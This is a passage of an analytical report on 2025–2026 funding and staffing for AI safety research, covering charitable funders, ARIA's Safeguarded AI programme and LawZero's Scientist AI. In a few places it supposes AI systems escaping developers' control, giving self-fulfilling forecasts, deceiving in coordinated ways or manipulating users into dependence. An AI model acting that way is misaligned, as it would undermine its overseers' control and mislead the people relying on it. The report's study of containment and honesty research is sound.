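No other charitable funder was close to this size in 2025. The table gives approximate figures for AI safety in the broad sense, which for most funders includes policy. The 2026 figures, except Coefficient Giving's, are plans or rough mid-year projections.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351M | over $1B |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M |
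| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $20–40M |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30M | $100M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M |
| Manifund | $6M | $6M |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $3M | not projected |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |

Coefficient Giving accounts for about 70% of the 2025 column. The other funders' totals are not broken down by the three fields, but their stated interests give some indication of where the money goes. Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, made 27 grants from its $10 million safety programme, an average of about $370,000, mainly for academic research. Macroscopic focuses on misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems, so most of its $30 million probably falls outside all three fields. The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects. These are too small to affect the totals much,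 but they may support independent researchers whom a count of organisations would miss.

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is the most important new funder of 2026. It has announced $130 million in grants so far and plans to give away $1 billion this year across all its causes. The $250 million in the table is a guess at how much will go to AI safety. That figure is too high for technical research alone, because the foundation's "AI resilience" programme also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. Its money is best left out of the field totals until it publishes enough individual grants to classify by field.

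Adding up the table would also count some money twice, because Longview mostly advises other donors and BlueDot began making its own grants in 2026 after receiving support from Coefficient Giving. Adding amounts from recipients' announcements would cause more double counting. The research nonprofit FAR.AI secured over $30 million in commitments in 2025 from several funders, including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Those commitments should already be in the funders' own totals. They also pay for both research and fieldbuilding, so they can't be assigned to one field without a breakdown from FAR.AI.

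Arb Research's yearly survey of the field names the funders of many research agendas but doesn't compile what they gave. For work on making models forget dangerous knowledge, for instance, it lists Coefficient Giving, the MacArthur Foundation, two government institutes and industry laboratories, but gives no amounts. Coefficient Giving also paid for the survey.

### Charitable money for guaranteed-safe AI

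ARIA's programme is publicly funded, so the charitable total for guaranteed-safe AI depends on grants to smaller recipients, such as Atlas Computing and the Beneficial AI Foundation. Neither appears among the 41 grants. This is weak evidence that they lack funding, because the sample covers only a few months of one funder's giving, and other donors may support them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund seems a likely place to look, because its donor, Jaan Tallinn, lists safety specifications for AI among his priorities, along with off-switches and controls built into hardware.

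Searching a grants database for words like "proof" can turn up work that isn't guaranteed-safe AI. Open Philanthropy lists $615,000 to the University of Illinois for "Zero-knowledge Proofs for Secure AI Audits". A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A company could use one to show an auditor that it had run a particular test on a particular model while keeping the model secret. That would be useful for oversight, but the proof would establish only that the test took place and what the result was, not that the model's next action was safe.

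It is less clear whether the University of Texas grant on computational complexity theory counts as guaranteed-safe AI. Complexity theory studies how much computation different problems require, and could help explain when a weak verifier can check the work of a much stronger AI. It could equally help with interpretability, for example by showing which facts about a network would take too much computation to find. If the whole $1.65 million counts as guaranteed-safe AI, that field received more than interpretability, which received $1.56 million across the 41 grants. If none of it does, guaranteed-safe AI received no money that can be identified from the grant titles.

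A larger sample would make the comparison depend less on one title, but it wouldn't remove the ambiguity. For a field this small, it would be more efficient to start from the recipients. Someone could list the few dozen people and groups known to work on guaranteed-safe AI, ask each who pays for the work, and check the answers against the databases. That would also find university groups whose grants have general titles, and donors who don't publish a database.

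## How much public money goes to each field?

Britain's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme is the public money easiest to assign to one of the three fields. The funding agency ARIA launched it to develop guaranteed-safe AI, but has since cancelled the largest award it had planned and made cybersecurity the first application. Either £59 million, £39 million or £29 million of the programme counts as guaranteed-safe AI, depending on how strictly one defines the field. All three figures are commitments, not money paid out.

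ARIA's £59 million figure excludes other public funding for safety research. Britain's AI Security Institute employs safety researchers and funds others through its Alignment Project, and public agencies in the United States, Canada and the European Union also pay for safety research.

### The original budget

ARIA is a research funder created by Parliament and sponsored by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It gives its programme directors wide freedom to design programmes and choose projects. David Dalrymple, the lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, was the first director of this programme. Nora Ammann, who had worked on it from the start, has since succeeded him. She says the programme started in mid-2024 and expects it to finish at the end of 2027. Spread evenly over those three and a half years, £59 million is about £17 million a year.

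ARIA's programme began with three technical areas. The first would build tools for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs. The second would adapt AI systems to do much of that work, and the third would try out the results in fields such as energy and medicine. ARIA offered the money through separate calls for proposals, most with a first phase and a planned second.

| Part of the programme | Sum in the call | Recipients planned | Time allowed |
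|---|---|---|---|
| Theory, first phase | up to £3.5M | 10–16 | to September 2025 |
| Theory, second phase | £1.9M (estimate) | not stated | September 2025 to September 2026 |
| Backend software and interfaces | £14.2M | 3–6 | 27–30 months |
| Sociotechnical research, first phase | £3.4M | 2–6 | up to 18 months |
| Machine learning, first phase | £1M | up to 5 | 3.5 months |
| Machine learning, second phase | £18M | 1 | 2026 and 2027 |
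| Applications, first phase | £5.4M | about 10 | to March 2026 |
| Applications, second phase | £8.4M | 2–4 | from 2026 |
| **Total** | **£55.8M** | | |

The estimate for a second year of theory comes from ARIA's *Safeguarded AI TA1.1 Theory Call for proposals* (2024). The sum for sociotechnical research comes from a funding listing by Innovate UK Business Connect, *ARIA: Safeguarded AI - TA1.4 Sociotechnical Integration*. Innovate UK Business Connect also published the limit for the first year of theory. ARIA's call for the second phase of applications gives £8.4 million on one page and £8.2 million on another. Using the larger figure leaves £3.2 million of the £59 million for work without a published sum, such as the second phase of sociotechnical research that ARIA had in mind.

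The £14.2 million for software is the easiest part to classify, because ARIA told applicants that it wouldn't fund approaches to AI safety without formal quantitative guarantees. The money is conditional, as ARIA planned to review each team after 12 months and close any project with no viable way forward.

Other parts are harder to count as technical research. The sociotechnical money is for economists, lawyers and social scientists working on questions such as who should decide how much risk is acceptable. In the first phase of the applications work, ARIA wanted teams to learn what customers needed, find data and draft simple models by hand. One team, led by the startup HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved, according to ARIA. This work is needed before anyone can write a realistic specification, but much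 of it is market research.

### Twenty-two theory projects

The earlier headcounts for guaranteed-safe AI were limited by the lack of a list of names. ARIA provides a partial one, naming 25 leads for the 22 theory projects it lists.

| Lead | Institution | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Ohad Kammar | University of Edinburgh | Core representation for the programme |
| Fabio Zanasi | University College London | String diagrams for probabilistic processes |
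| Alessandro Abate | University of Oxford | Formal certification of AI agents |
| Radu Calinescu | University of York | Stochastic modelling and verification |
| Ekaterina Komendantskaya, Robert Atkey | Southampton and Heriot-Watt; Strathclyde | Logic for verified machine learning |
| Vanessa Kosoy | Association of Long Term Existence and Resilience | Learning-theoretic AI safety |
| Nobuko Yoshida | University of Oxford | Protocols for distributed processes |
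| David Corfield | Independent | Philosophical applied category theory |
| David Jaz Myers | Topos Research UK | Categorical systems theory |
| Filippo Bonchi | University of Pisa | Coalgebraic metrics |
| Matteo Capucci | Independent | Theory of specification languages |
| Jade Master, Zans Mihejevs | Glasgow Lab for AI Verification | Programming for composable systems |
| Alexandra Silva | University College London; Cornell | Reasoning about randomised systems |
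| Sam Staton | University of Oxford | Categorical probability |
| Amar Hadzihasanovic | Tallinn University of Technology | Petri nets |
| Alex Kavvos | University of Bristol | Event structures as world models |
| Mirco Giacobbe | University of Birmingham | Supermartingale certificates |
| Stefano Gogioso | Hashberg Ltd | Verification of neural networks |
| Fernando Rosas | University of Sussex | Computational mechanics and world models |
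| Pawel Sobocinski | Tallinn University of Technology | Diagrammatic probabilistic logic |
| Nicola Gambino | University of Manchester | Profunctors as a unified semantics |
| Vineet Rajani, Dominic Orchard | University of Kent | Types for probabilistic programs |

Many of these subjects belong to category theory, the mathematics of how structures relate and combine. Ammann's programme relies on it because engineers describe the parts of a real system in different ways, using differential equations for a generator, for example, and discrete steps for its software. The theory teams are looking for one language that can express and combine all of these descriptions.

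Giacobbe's project is closer to the gatekeeper itself. A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its present one. Suppose a researcher gives every state of a system a score of zero or more, gives every unsafe state a score of at least 1, and proves that the score never rises on average from one step to the next. If the system starts with a score of 0.01, the chance that it ever reaches an unsafe state is at most 1%. A supermartingale does for systems with random disturbances roughly what a Lyapunov function does for predictable ones. The bound holds only relative to the world model.

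The list suggests that the lowest published headcounts are too low. McAleese estimated 1 FTE for ARIA, and Arb Research's range for the whole field starts at 10. If each of the 25 leads spent half their time on the work, they would add up to 12.5 FTEs, not counting their students and assistants. ARIA encouraged applicants to offer a majority of their time, though some leads may have given less.

The budget supports a similar figure. If all 22 projects shared the £3.5 million for the first year, they received about £159,000 each. At an assumed £100,000–200,000 per FTE-year, the £3.5 million would pay for 18 to 35 FTEs. The planned budget for the second year was a little over half as large, so the headcount may have fallen between 2025 and 2026 unless ARIA added money.

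### How ARIA cancelled its largest award

The machine-learning money was for the gatekeeper. In April 2025 ARIA described a workflow with two kinds of AI. Weaker systems would help experts write the world model and the safety specification. A much more capable system, too dangerous to release, would work inside a secure box. It would design a solution to a particular task, such as a controller for a power grid, and produce a certificate that the solution met the specification.

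ARIA offered £1 million to as many as five teams, each with the equivalent of one or two full-time staff, to spend three and a half months planning an organisation that could do this. In June it opened the competition for the £18 million award. ARIA wanted one British nonprofit with strong security and a board whose only duty was to the public interest, and it barred companies and universities from hosting the work directly. Applicants also had to show that, if chosen, they would receive at least £3.6 million from other funders. The deadline was 1 October, and ARIA had warned that it might choose nobody.

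As the deadline approached, Dalrymple came to think that choosing nobody was the most likely outcome. He explained why in an interview that November, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Each of the last four or five leading AI models had been more capable than he expected, so he thought many of the abilities the award was meant to fund would soon arrive without it. He mentioned this to Ammann and to ARIA's chief technology officer, Antony Rowstron, who asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did Ilan Gur, then ARIA's chief executive.

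No nonprofit received the £18 million award, and the £3.6 million promised by other funders depended on it. Only the first phase, with at most £1 million, went ahead. An analyst adding up commitments in the summer of 2025 could reasonably have recorded the full £21.6 million for the new nonprofit.

Dalrymple's reason is sound for the technical half of the award, because it makes little sense for a public funder to pay a new organisation to develop something that companies are about to sell. In 2026 Ammann's team cited a test in which researchers gave ready-made language models 12,504 formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in a language called Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean.

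His reason is weaker for the other half. ARIA had also wanted an institution that could contain a dangerous system and decide responsibly what to let out, and it had made governance and security a central test for applicants. More capable commercial models don't provide such an institution and probably make one more useful. Neither the interview nor the later thesis includes a proposed replacement for it.

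ARIA made a second cut in early 2026, dropping the planned £8.4 million phase on applications in systems where software controls physical equipment. Projects from the first phase could run to their scheduled end. The original plan had assumed that developers might keep the most dangerous AI off the open market, which would create an opportunity to demonstrate a safer way to release it. ARIA now considered that assumption false.

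Ammann's May 2026 thesis moves the £18 million to tooling. The plan includes a proof database designed for many AI agents working at once. An agent could make saving a new fact conditional on a proof, which the database would check during the save, so other agents could build on the result without rechecking it. Ammann also wants better ways for people to review the specifications and assumptions, because a proof checker can't catch mistakes in them.

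### Two meanings of "TA2"

ARIA numbers its technical areas, and the numbers changed in the May 2026 thesis.

| Label | Before the change | Since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TA1 | Scaffolding: theory, software, interfaces, sociotechnical research | Tooling, with the same four parts |
| TA2 | Machine learning, now cancelled | Applications, starting with cybersecurity |
| TA3 | Applications in physical systems | No longer in use |

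The cancelled award was £18 million for TA2, and the new cybersecurity call offers £20 million, also for TA2. Someone who matches documents by label could mistake the call for a revised version of the award, although the £18 million went to TA1.

The calls also add up to more than the programme's budget. The earlier calls that ARIA didn't cancel come to £29.4 million. Adding £18 million for tooling and £20 million for cybersecurity makes £67.4 million, £8.4 million more than the £59 million ARIA still gives as the budget. Some of the earlier calls may have cost less than planned, part of the £18 million may be paying for work already on the list, or ARIA may not spend the whole £20 million. Until ARIA publishes a revised budget, the total of the calls isn't a reliable figure for the size of the programme.

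### The 2026 cybersecurity call

The call of 20 May 2026 is for security software with machine-checked proofs of its most important properties. Ammann's team plan to give three to six "blue teams" roughly £2.5–3.5 million each to build it, and one "red team" £2–3 million to attack it. In each eight-week cycle, a blue team spends six weeks building a component and proving its properties, the red team spends a week trying to break it, and the blue team spends the last week studying the results and picking a harder target.

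Three blue teams and a red team could cost as little as £9.5 million, and six blue teams and a red team as much as £24 million, so the £20 million is one of several possible totals. A total near the bottom of the range would bring the whole programme back under £59 million.

Funding can be a poor guide to headcount, as this call shows. Ammann's team expect each blue team to have two to four people, for a total of 6 to 24, and to budget up to £200,000 per cycle, on average, for computing. A team that starts in September 2026 and finishes in November 2027 has time for about eight cycles, so it could spend £1.6 million on computing, or roughly half of its award. Each person would cost between £0.5 million and £1.4 million a year. Assuming £250,000 per FTE-year, the £20 million would imply 64 people, far more than the plan provides for even with a red team added.

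ARIA hoped to notify the first winners by 31 July 2026 and have them start on 1 September, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA: Safeguarded AI - Cybersecurity*. In late 2026 ARIA still said it would announce the winners in the coming months. Blue teams can keep applying, and a later version of the listing gives 31 October as the next cut-off and 30 November for decisions. ARIA has reserved the right to award nothing in a given round. The £20 million is therefore best recorded as a commitment with no published awards, though some teams may already be at work.

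### Is it still guaranteed-safe AI?

In August 2024 ARIA told applicants that it would not fund work on verified software. It said such software suited a simplified gatekeeper very well, because the specification already contains all the world model the software needs. But ARIA exists to change what people think is possible, and it thought AI researchers already accepted verified software as possible and valuable. Less than two years later, it put £20 million into this area.

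ARIA has long regarded verified software as a simple case of guaranteed-safe AI, but the purpose of the work has changed. The first plan was to persuade governments and companies to release powerful AI only through a gatekeeper, but Ammann has largely given up on reaching that agreement in time. The new plan is to leave fewer weaknesses for attackers to exploit, on the assumption that they will have powerful AI.

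There is a decent case for counting all of it. AI agents will write much of the code and search for the proofs, and a small verifier will check their output before it is accepted. Verified defences would also limit what an AI could do if it escaped its developers' control. One possible target for verification is the software that runs AI models, and a proof about that software could help contain a model. The theory and tooling work still covers neural controllers, uncertain world models and limits on the probability of harm.

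The case against starts with what the verified components do. Dalrymple's leading example is a firewall that protects connections between, say, a power station and its control room. A perfect firewall restricts what reaches the power station from outside, but it doesn't stop an AI that the operators installed from giving a dangerous command.

Even as a defence against hostile AI, the approach is limited. A flawless proof would not stop an AI that persuades an employee to hand over a password. Ammann's team exclude attacks that deceive people, exploit badly configured systems or corrupt a supplier's software. They estimate that the remaining, purely technical attacks account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks worldwide.

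If the only test is whether a verifier checks an AI system's output, the field will also include more and more ordinary software as engineers hand their coding to AI. Defining the field by purpose gives it a more stable boundary. The field's total excludes the funding rounds of Harmonic and Axiom because those companies aren't trying to constrain AI systems, and the same rule excludes ARIA's cybersecurity call. The extra £18 million for tooling is harder to classify because it will serve both purposes.

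| What counts as guaranteed-safe AI | Commitment | Per year, mid-2024 to end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole programme | £59M | £16.9M |
| Everything except the cybersecurity call | £39M | £11.1M |
| Only the surviving calls from before the change of direction | £29.4M | £8.4M |

The middle figure is the most consistent with the treatment of companies. It depends on the £59 million being a firm limit and the cybersecurity call using its full £20 million, and it would be higher if the call cost less. The lowest figure is too strict, because a team building a gatekeeper would need a database for world models and proofs.

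By late 2026, ARIA had also moved the programme from an area called "Mathematics for Safe AI" to one called "Trust Everything, Everywhere".

### What ARIA has awarded and paid

Every quarter ARIA publishes lists of the contracts and grants it has signed above £25,000, and it names the programme for most of the research awards. These lists are better evidence than the calls for proposals because they record how much each recipient will get.

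| Recipient | Signed | Sum | Months | Programme named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroth Research | July 2025 | £994,424 | 15 | Safeguarded AI |
| Manufacturing Technology Centre | July 2025 | £99,975 | 3 | Safeguarded AI |
| Topos Research UK (addition to a grant) | January 2026 | £597,300 | 12 | None |
| Timaeus | February 2026 | £186,017 | 6 | Safeguarded AI |

ARIA (2025) lists the two July awards. An earlier list by ARIA (2025) includes an April award to the AI & Democracy Foundation, also under Safeguarded AI. The 2026 entries come from ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2026), where the grant to Timaeus was the only new one labelled with the programme's name in the first three months of the year. These are examples from a few quarters, not a total for the programme.

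ARIA's £186,017 grant to Timaeus counts as guaranteed-safe AI if classified by programme, but as interpretability if classified by recipient, because McAleese lists Timaeus as an interpretability organisation. The sum is small relative to ARIA's total, but it would add noticeably to the one grant in the charitable sample that clearly went to interpretability.

Topos leads one of the 22 theory projects, and the addition brought its grant to £1,072,446, almost seven times the average for a theory project in the first year. The addition could well be part of the new money for tooling, but ARIA's entry for Topos doesn't name the programme, so the money is only probably from Safeguarded AI.

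Payments are even harder to assign. In January 2026 ARIA paid HASH two invoices, for £193,251 and £62,145. It labelled both "Research Project", as it did for work on climate and robotics. HASH leads one of Safeguarded AI's applications teams, so all £255,396 may belong to that programme, unless HASH has another grant from ARIA. Inferring the programme from the recipient doesn't work for large universities. Imperial College London received ten payments in the same quarter, and the invoices don't show which programmes they were for.

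In ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2025—26* (2026), its chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, puts total commitments across all programmes at more than £500 million, supporting more than 200 teams. Safeguarded AI therefore accounts for at most about 12% of what ARIA has committed. Fisher's total also counts money committed, not necessarily spent, and some of the contracts last for years. For example, ARIA signed a five-year climate grant of £15.5 million in April 2025, and most of that money won't reach the recipient until well after the end of the financial year.

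Without a breakdown of payments by programme, the most useful annual figure is still an average of the commitment. It probably overstates spending in 2024 and 2025, because the theory teams were small, the software teams weren't due to start until June 2025, and the most expensive part of the original plan never began. Spending should be highest in 2027 if the tooling and cybersecurity projects keep to their schedules.

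### Public money outside the programme

We can't infer from ARIA's figures how governments divide their support between interpretability and guaranteed-safe AI. Safeguarded AI exists because one agency backed one director's plan for formal guarantees. If ARIA had hired an interpretability researcher instead of Dalrymple, the public figures for the two fields might look quite different. A field that depends so heavily on a single programme can also shrink quickly, as guaranteed-safe AI did in the funding figures when ARIA stopped the £18 million competition.

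The AI Security Institute is the other large British source of public support, and its money is harder to divide by field. According to DSIT, the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced AI models. This is evaluation work, which fits McAleese's decision to put all 50 of its FTEs in that category. But some of its staff, though far from all, work on interpretability by studying models' activations. Counting its full budget as interpretability funding would be a much bigger error than counting none of it. Grants from its Alignment Project also have to be classified one by one, because "alignment" covers all three fields and more.

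The institute and ARIA also signed a collaboration agreement in July 2025. Any project they fund jointly could therefore be counted twice.

The total for American public money depends on how far back we count. DARPA, the American defence research agency, ran a programme called HACMS, which Fisher created before she came to ARIA. Its engineers used formally verified software to protect real vehicles, including a helicopter with people aboard, and the software withstood sustained attack. Ammann's team treat HACMS as the main evidence that their plan can work.

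HACMS was ordinary formal verification, so the total for guaranteed-safe AI excludes it. One verified component it used was seL4, the core of an operating system. Verifying seL4's 9,300 lines of code took skilled people about 27 person-years, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. But excluding such programmes hides the fact that ARIA is building on decades of public spending on proofs.

A second ARIA programme, Scaling Trust, is near the field's boundary. It covers security when AI agents deal with one another, and one of its research tracks includes mathematical descriptions of hostile AI agents and the automatic verification of security protocols. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA: Scaling Trust - Tooling and Fundamental Research* describes a plan for three research centres with £2–3 million each, alongside 4 to 12 smaller teams. The centres alone would cost £6–9 million, more than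 both phases of Safeguarded AI's theory work. Some of the projects may put a verifier between an AI agent and its actions, and those would belong in the field's total, but the track titles aren't enough to identify them.

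## Who pays for non-agentic AI research, and how many people do it?

Nearly all the identifiable people and money in non-agentic AI research are at LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded to build Scientist AI. It had raised more than $35 million by August 2025 and had roughly 40 staff in July 2026. In September 2026 the governments of Canada and Germany promised it up to C$300 million. That is about $214 million at an assumed rate of C$1.40 to the US dollar, or six times what LawZero had raised by August 2025.

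### Money raised and money promised

Bengio began work on what became LawZero in the spring of 2024, according to Patriquin's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (2026). He launched it in June 2025 with nearly $30 million from donors including Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute. The figure comes from Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025). Bengio expected the money to last about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025).

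At $20 million a year, LawZero's $30 million in launch money would have lasted 18 months, until around December 2026. That rate is about $1.3 million a year for each of the 15 people on staff at launch, but LawZero was planning to hire, so the true cost per person was probably much lower.

In August 2025 the Gates Foundation added a grant for work on safety benchmarks and algorithms, which LawZero (2025) said brought the total it had raised to over $35 million. Hemmadi (2025) reported in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* that LawZero didn't disclose the size of the grant. It may be less than the $5 million increase since June, because other donors may have contributed in that time. A total "raised" can also include gifts that donors have promised but not yet paid.

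*Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the federal government had signed a letter of intent to become a "meaningful backer" of LawZero. Such a letter records a plan to reach an agreement and usually doesn't oblige anyone to pay. LawZero couldn't yet say how much it was asking for. Five months later its executive director, Sam Ramadori, told Patriquin that he was still seeking federal money, so the February letter was not an award.

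| Date | Source | Sum | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Launch donors | nearly $30M | Raised |
| August 2025 | Gates Foundation and possibly others | total now over $35M | Raised |
| February 2026 | Canada | none given | Letter of intent |
| July 2026 | NVIDIA | computing resources | Donation in kind |
| September 2026 | Canada and Germany | up to C$300M | Commitment |

NVIDIA's donation, which LawZero (2026) announced in July, isn't cash, so it doesn't belong in a total of money raised unless someone estimates its cash value.

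### The C$300 million commitment

In its September announcement, LawZero (2026) described the government money as a commitment of "up to" C$300 million, so it could receive less. The announcement includes no schedule or conditions. Some of the coverage omitted "up to". BetaKit, for example, reported in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that LawZero had "secured" the full sum.

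LawZero (2026) gave the sum as 300 million US dollars in the headline of the German version, but in Canadian dollars in the text below. Using the headline figure would overstate the commitment by about 40%.

Canada is contributing C$150 million and Germany €100 million, or just over C$160 million, according to a Polish report by TVN24, *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. The total is slightly above the announced ceiling, probably because of rounding or the exchange rate.

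The commitment is hard to turn into an annual figure because nobody has said how long the money has to last. If the governments paid all of it evenly, LawZero would receive about $71 million a year over three years or about $43 million a year over five. Either would be more than double the $20 million a year that Bengio's estimate implied at launch.

LawZero plans to spend the money on researchers, an office in Berlin and a dedicated computing facility in Canada, which it will set up with Hypertec and 5C. The facility could take a large share. If LawZero employed 100 people for three years at $300,000 each a year, they would cost $90 million, leaving $124 million for everything else. Dividing the whole commitment by the same three-year cost per person would give a staff of 238 rather than 100.

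The ministers who announced the funding had other reasons for it besides safety. Solomon spoke of "sovereign AI capacity", his colleague Mélanie Joly of good jobs, and Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, of technological sovereignty. A computing facility in Canada serves those aims even if Scientist AI never works. The money still counts as funding for non-agentic AI because LawZero will use the computers for that research, but the other aims make it weaker evidence that governments consider this approach the most promising.

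LawZero chose to be a nonprofit partly to protect itself from market and government pressure, according to BetaKit. If the two governments pay the full amount, they will have supplied about 86% of the funding LawZero has publicly reported.

### How many of the staff are researchers?

Reports from the launch confused staff with researchers. SiliconANGLE counted 15 staff, Campus Technology counted 15 researchers, and TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* mentions "over a dozen researchers". SiliconANGLE's description is the safest, since in an organisation of 15 employees some usually raise money or run the office.

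By July 2026 LawZero had roughly 40 staff, and Ramadori told Patriquin he could see it reaching 100 within a year and well over 300 eventually. In February, Solomon had spoken of a campaign to grow past 200. Reaching 100 within a year would be ambitious, because LawZero added about 25 people in its first 13 months and would have to add about 60 in the next 12.

LawZero doesn't appear to publish how many of its employees are researchers. Its *Team* page lists eight leadership posts, three in research and five in general management, recruitment, law, operations and marketing. Managers aren't a representative sample of the staff, so these numbers can't be used to estimate the share of all employees who do research.

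McAleese estimated that LawZero had 10 technical FTEs in September 2025, three months after it launched with 15 staff, which suggests that about two-thirds of the staff were technical. If that share still held in July 2026, about 27 of LawZero's 40 staff were researchers. A share between half and four-fifths would mean 20 to 32 researchers. Arb Research's November 2025 estimate of 1–10 FTEs for Scientist AI is therefore probably out of date.

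The same page also lists eight people whose titles are at other institutions, including the head of Transluce and the chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute. Counting them as LawZero researchers would be a mistake, because McAleese already counts Transluce under interpretability and the institute under evaluations, and outside advisers may give LawZero only a few days a year.

### What LawZero has published

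In the summer of 2026 Bengio's team released *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a theoretical paper on how to train an AI to make predictions without having goals of its own. The team are trying to prevent what they call implicit agency, where a system picks up goals that nobody gave it. This can happen because a language model is trained first to imitate people, who have goals, and then to give answers that people approve of.

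As a first remedy, the team want the system to keep "someone claimed this" separate from "this is true" in its training data, so that it explains human writing instead of adopting the beliefs and aims in it. An online post saying the Earth is flat, for example, is evidence of what people claim, not of the Earth's shape. Bengio describes the result as a predictor that can honestly forecast what agents will do without being an agent itself.

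The second remedy is to reward the system only for how well its theories explain the data, never for the effects of its answers, a property the team calls consequence invariance. Suppose a widely trusted AI predicts that a bank will fail this week. Customers may withdraw their savings and make the prediction come true. If the developers then trained the system on how well its published forecasts turned out, it could learn to give answers that cause the events they describe.

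The team argue from these two choices that, under stated conditions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) argues that, to cause serious harm, the system would have to be dishonest in a coordinated way across many separate answers, and nothing in the training pushes it to do that.

This is a plausible argument against deliberate deception, but a system can also make coordinated mistakes without dishonesty. If a disaster requires ten wrong answers, each with a one in ten chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance of all ten is one in ten billion. The chance rises to one in ten if a single false "fact" in the training data causes all of them. So a developer relying on the result would need good evidence that its conditions hold for a real system.

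The paper also makes non-agentic AI harder to define, because the predictor takes no actions but the larger system around it may search for information or use tools. Separate code that people can audit would handle those actions, and a guardrail would withhold any answer it rated too risky. It makes sense to count the engineers who build this larger system, because the aim is to keep goals out of the part that does the reasoning, though a stricter definition could exclude them.

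LawZero's immediate product is also more modest than the theory. Catherine Saine, its vice-president of operations, told Patriquin that it first wants to build a guardrail for other companies' models, and might one day offer a complete alternative to ChatGPT or Claude. Bengio said at the launch that he wanted to demonstrate the method first, to persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training a system at the scale of the largest models. He thinks a guardrail must be at least as intelligent as the agent it monitors, so even the government money may cover only part of what he has in mind.

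### The overlap with guaranteed-safe AI

Bengio co-authored *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* and served as scientific director of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. Arb Research lists LawZero under both guaranteed-safe AI and Scientist AI, and names ARIA as one of Scientist AI's funders.

It is doubtful that ARIA has paid LawZero anything. LawZero leads none of the 22 theory projects that ARIA lists, and as a Montreal organisation it would have been a poor fit for the £18 million competition, which was for a British nonprofit. ARIA isn't among the donors named at the launch or in the September 2026 announcement, though the second list may be incomplete because LawZero introduced it with the word "including". Arb Research may have inferred the funding from Bengio's role, but ARIA could have paid him for directing the programme without giving LawZero a grant.

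LawZero's total should therefore include no ARIA money unless someone finds an award. Checking for one shouldn't be hard, since ARIA publishes its contracts and grants above £25,000.

The overlap in people is easier to show. Suppose an analyst counts 50 FTEs in guaranteed-safe AI, including LawZero's estimated 27 researchers, and then counts the same 27 under non-agentic design. Adding the two fields together would give 77 FTEs, although only 50 exist. Similarly, if ARIA did give LawZero £1 million, adding ARIA's £59 million budget to LawZero's total would count that £1 million twice.

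Charitable money is at more immediate risk of being counted twice. As with FAR.AI, the gifts from Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences should already be in those funders' own totals. Tallinn's gift is harder to trace because LawZero credits it to him "via the Silicon Valley Community Foundation". It may therefore be missing from the figures for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where an analyst would probably look first.

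The overlap between Mila and LawZero also makes researchers hard to count. Mila incubated LawZero, houses its office and serves as its operating partner, and many of LawZero's researchers have ties to Mila. Someone affiliated with both could be counted twice, once as an academic and once as nonprofit staff.

The technical overlap between non-agentic and guaranteed-safe AI research may be growing. LawZero has advertised for a *Mathematical Scientist for AI Safety Research* to help design capable systems with "probabilistic safety guarantees, under finite data and compute constraints". Dalrymple and colleagues gave a fairly low rating to guarantees that hold only in the limit of unlimited computing. A useful guarantee for a finite system would meet much of that objection.

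Scientist AI still wouldn't be a typical case of guaranteed-safe AI. The 2026 result concerns the chance that training produces a dishonest predictor. An honest predictor could give a reasonable estimate of harm without anyone proving that a system meets a safety specification. LawZero is therefore counted under non-agentic design, though some of its theorists work on both approaches.

### Tools, oracles and cognitive emulation

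The idea of an AI that only answers questions, which researchers call an oracle, is much older than LawZero. A related idea is tool AI, software that suggests a course of action and leaves people to carry it out, as a route planner does. Neither label guarantees that a system has no goals. An oracle whose goal is continued use could shape its answers to make people dependent on it, even if it can only write text. Work on oracles or tools therefore counts as non-agentic AI research only if the designers also try to keep the system from having such goals.

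This report excludes people who build prediction-only models such as weather models and programs that predict the shapes of proteins. These models have no goals and take no actions, but their builders aren't trying to make advanced AI safe. Including them all would make non-agentic AI a far larger field than interpretability. The report excludes companies that sell machine-checked mathematics for the same reason: they aren't trying to make advanced AI safe.

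A language model trained only to continue text is harder to classify. It looks non-agentic because its training objective is pure prediction, and some safety researchers have studied whether people could use such a model safely as a predictor. But the text it predicts comes from people with goals, and Bengio's team argue that imitating them is one of the ways implicit agency arises. Research on how to get honest predictions from such a model could count as non-agentic AI research, but ordinary work on training one doesn't.

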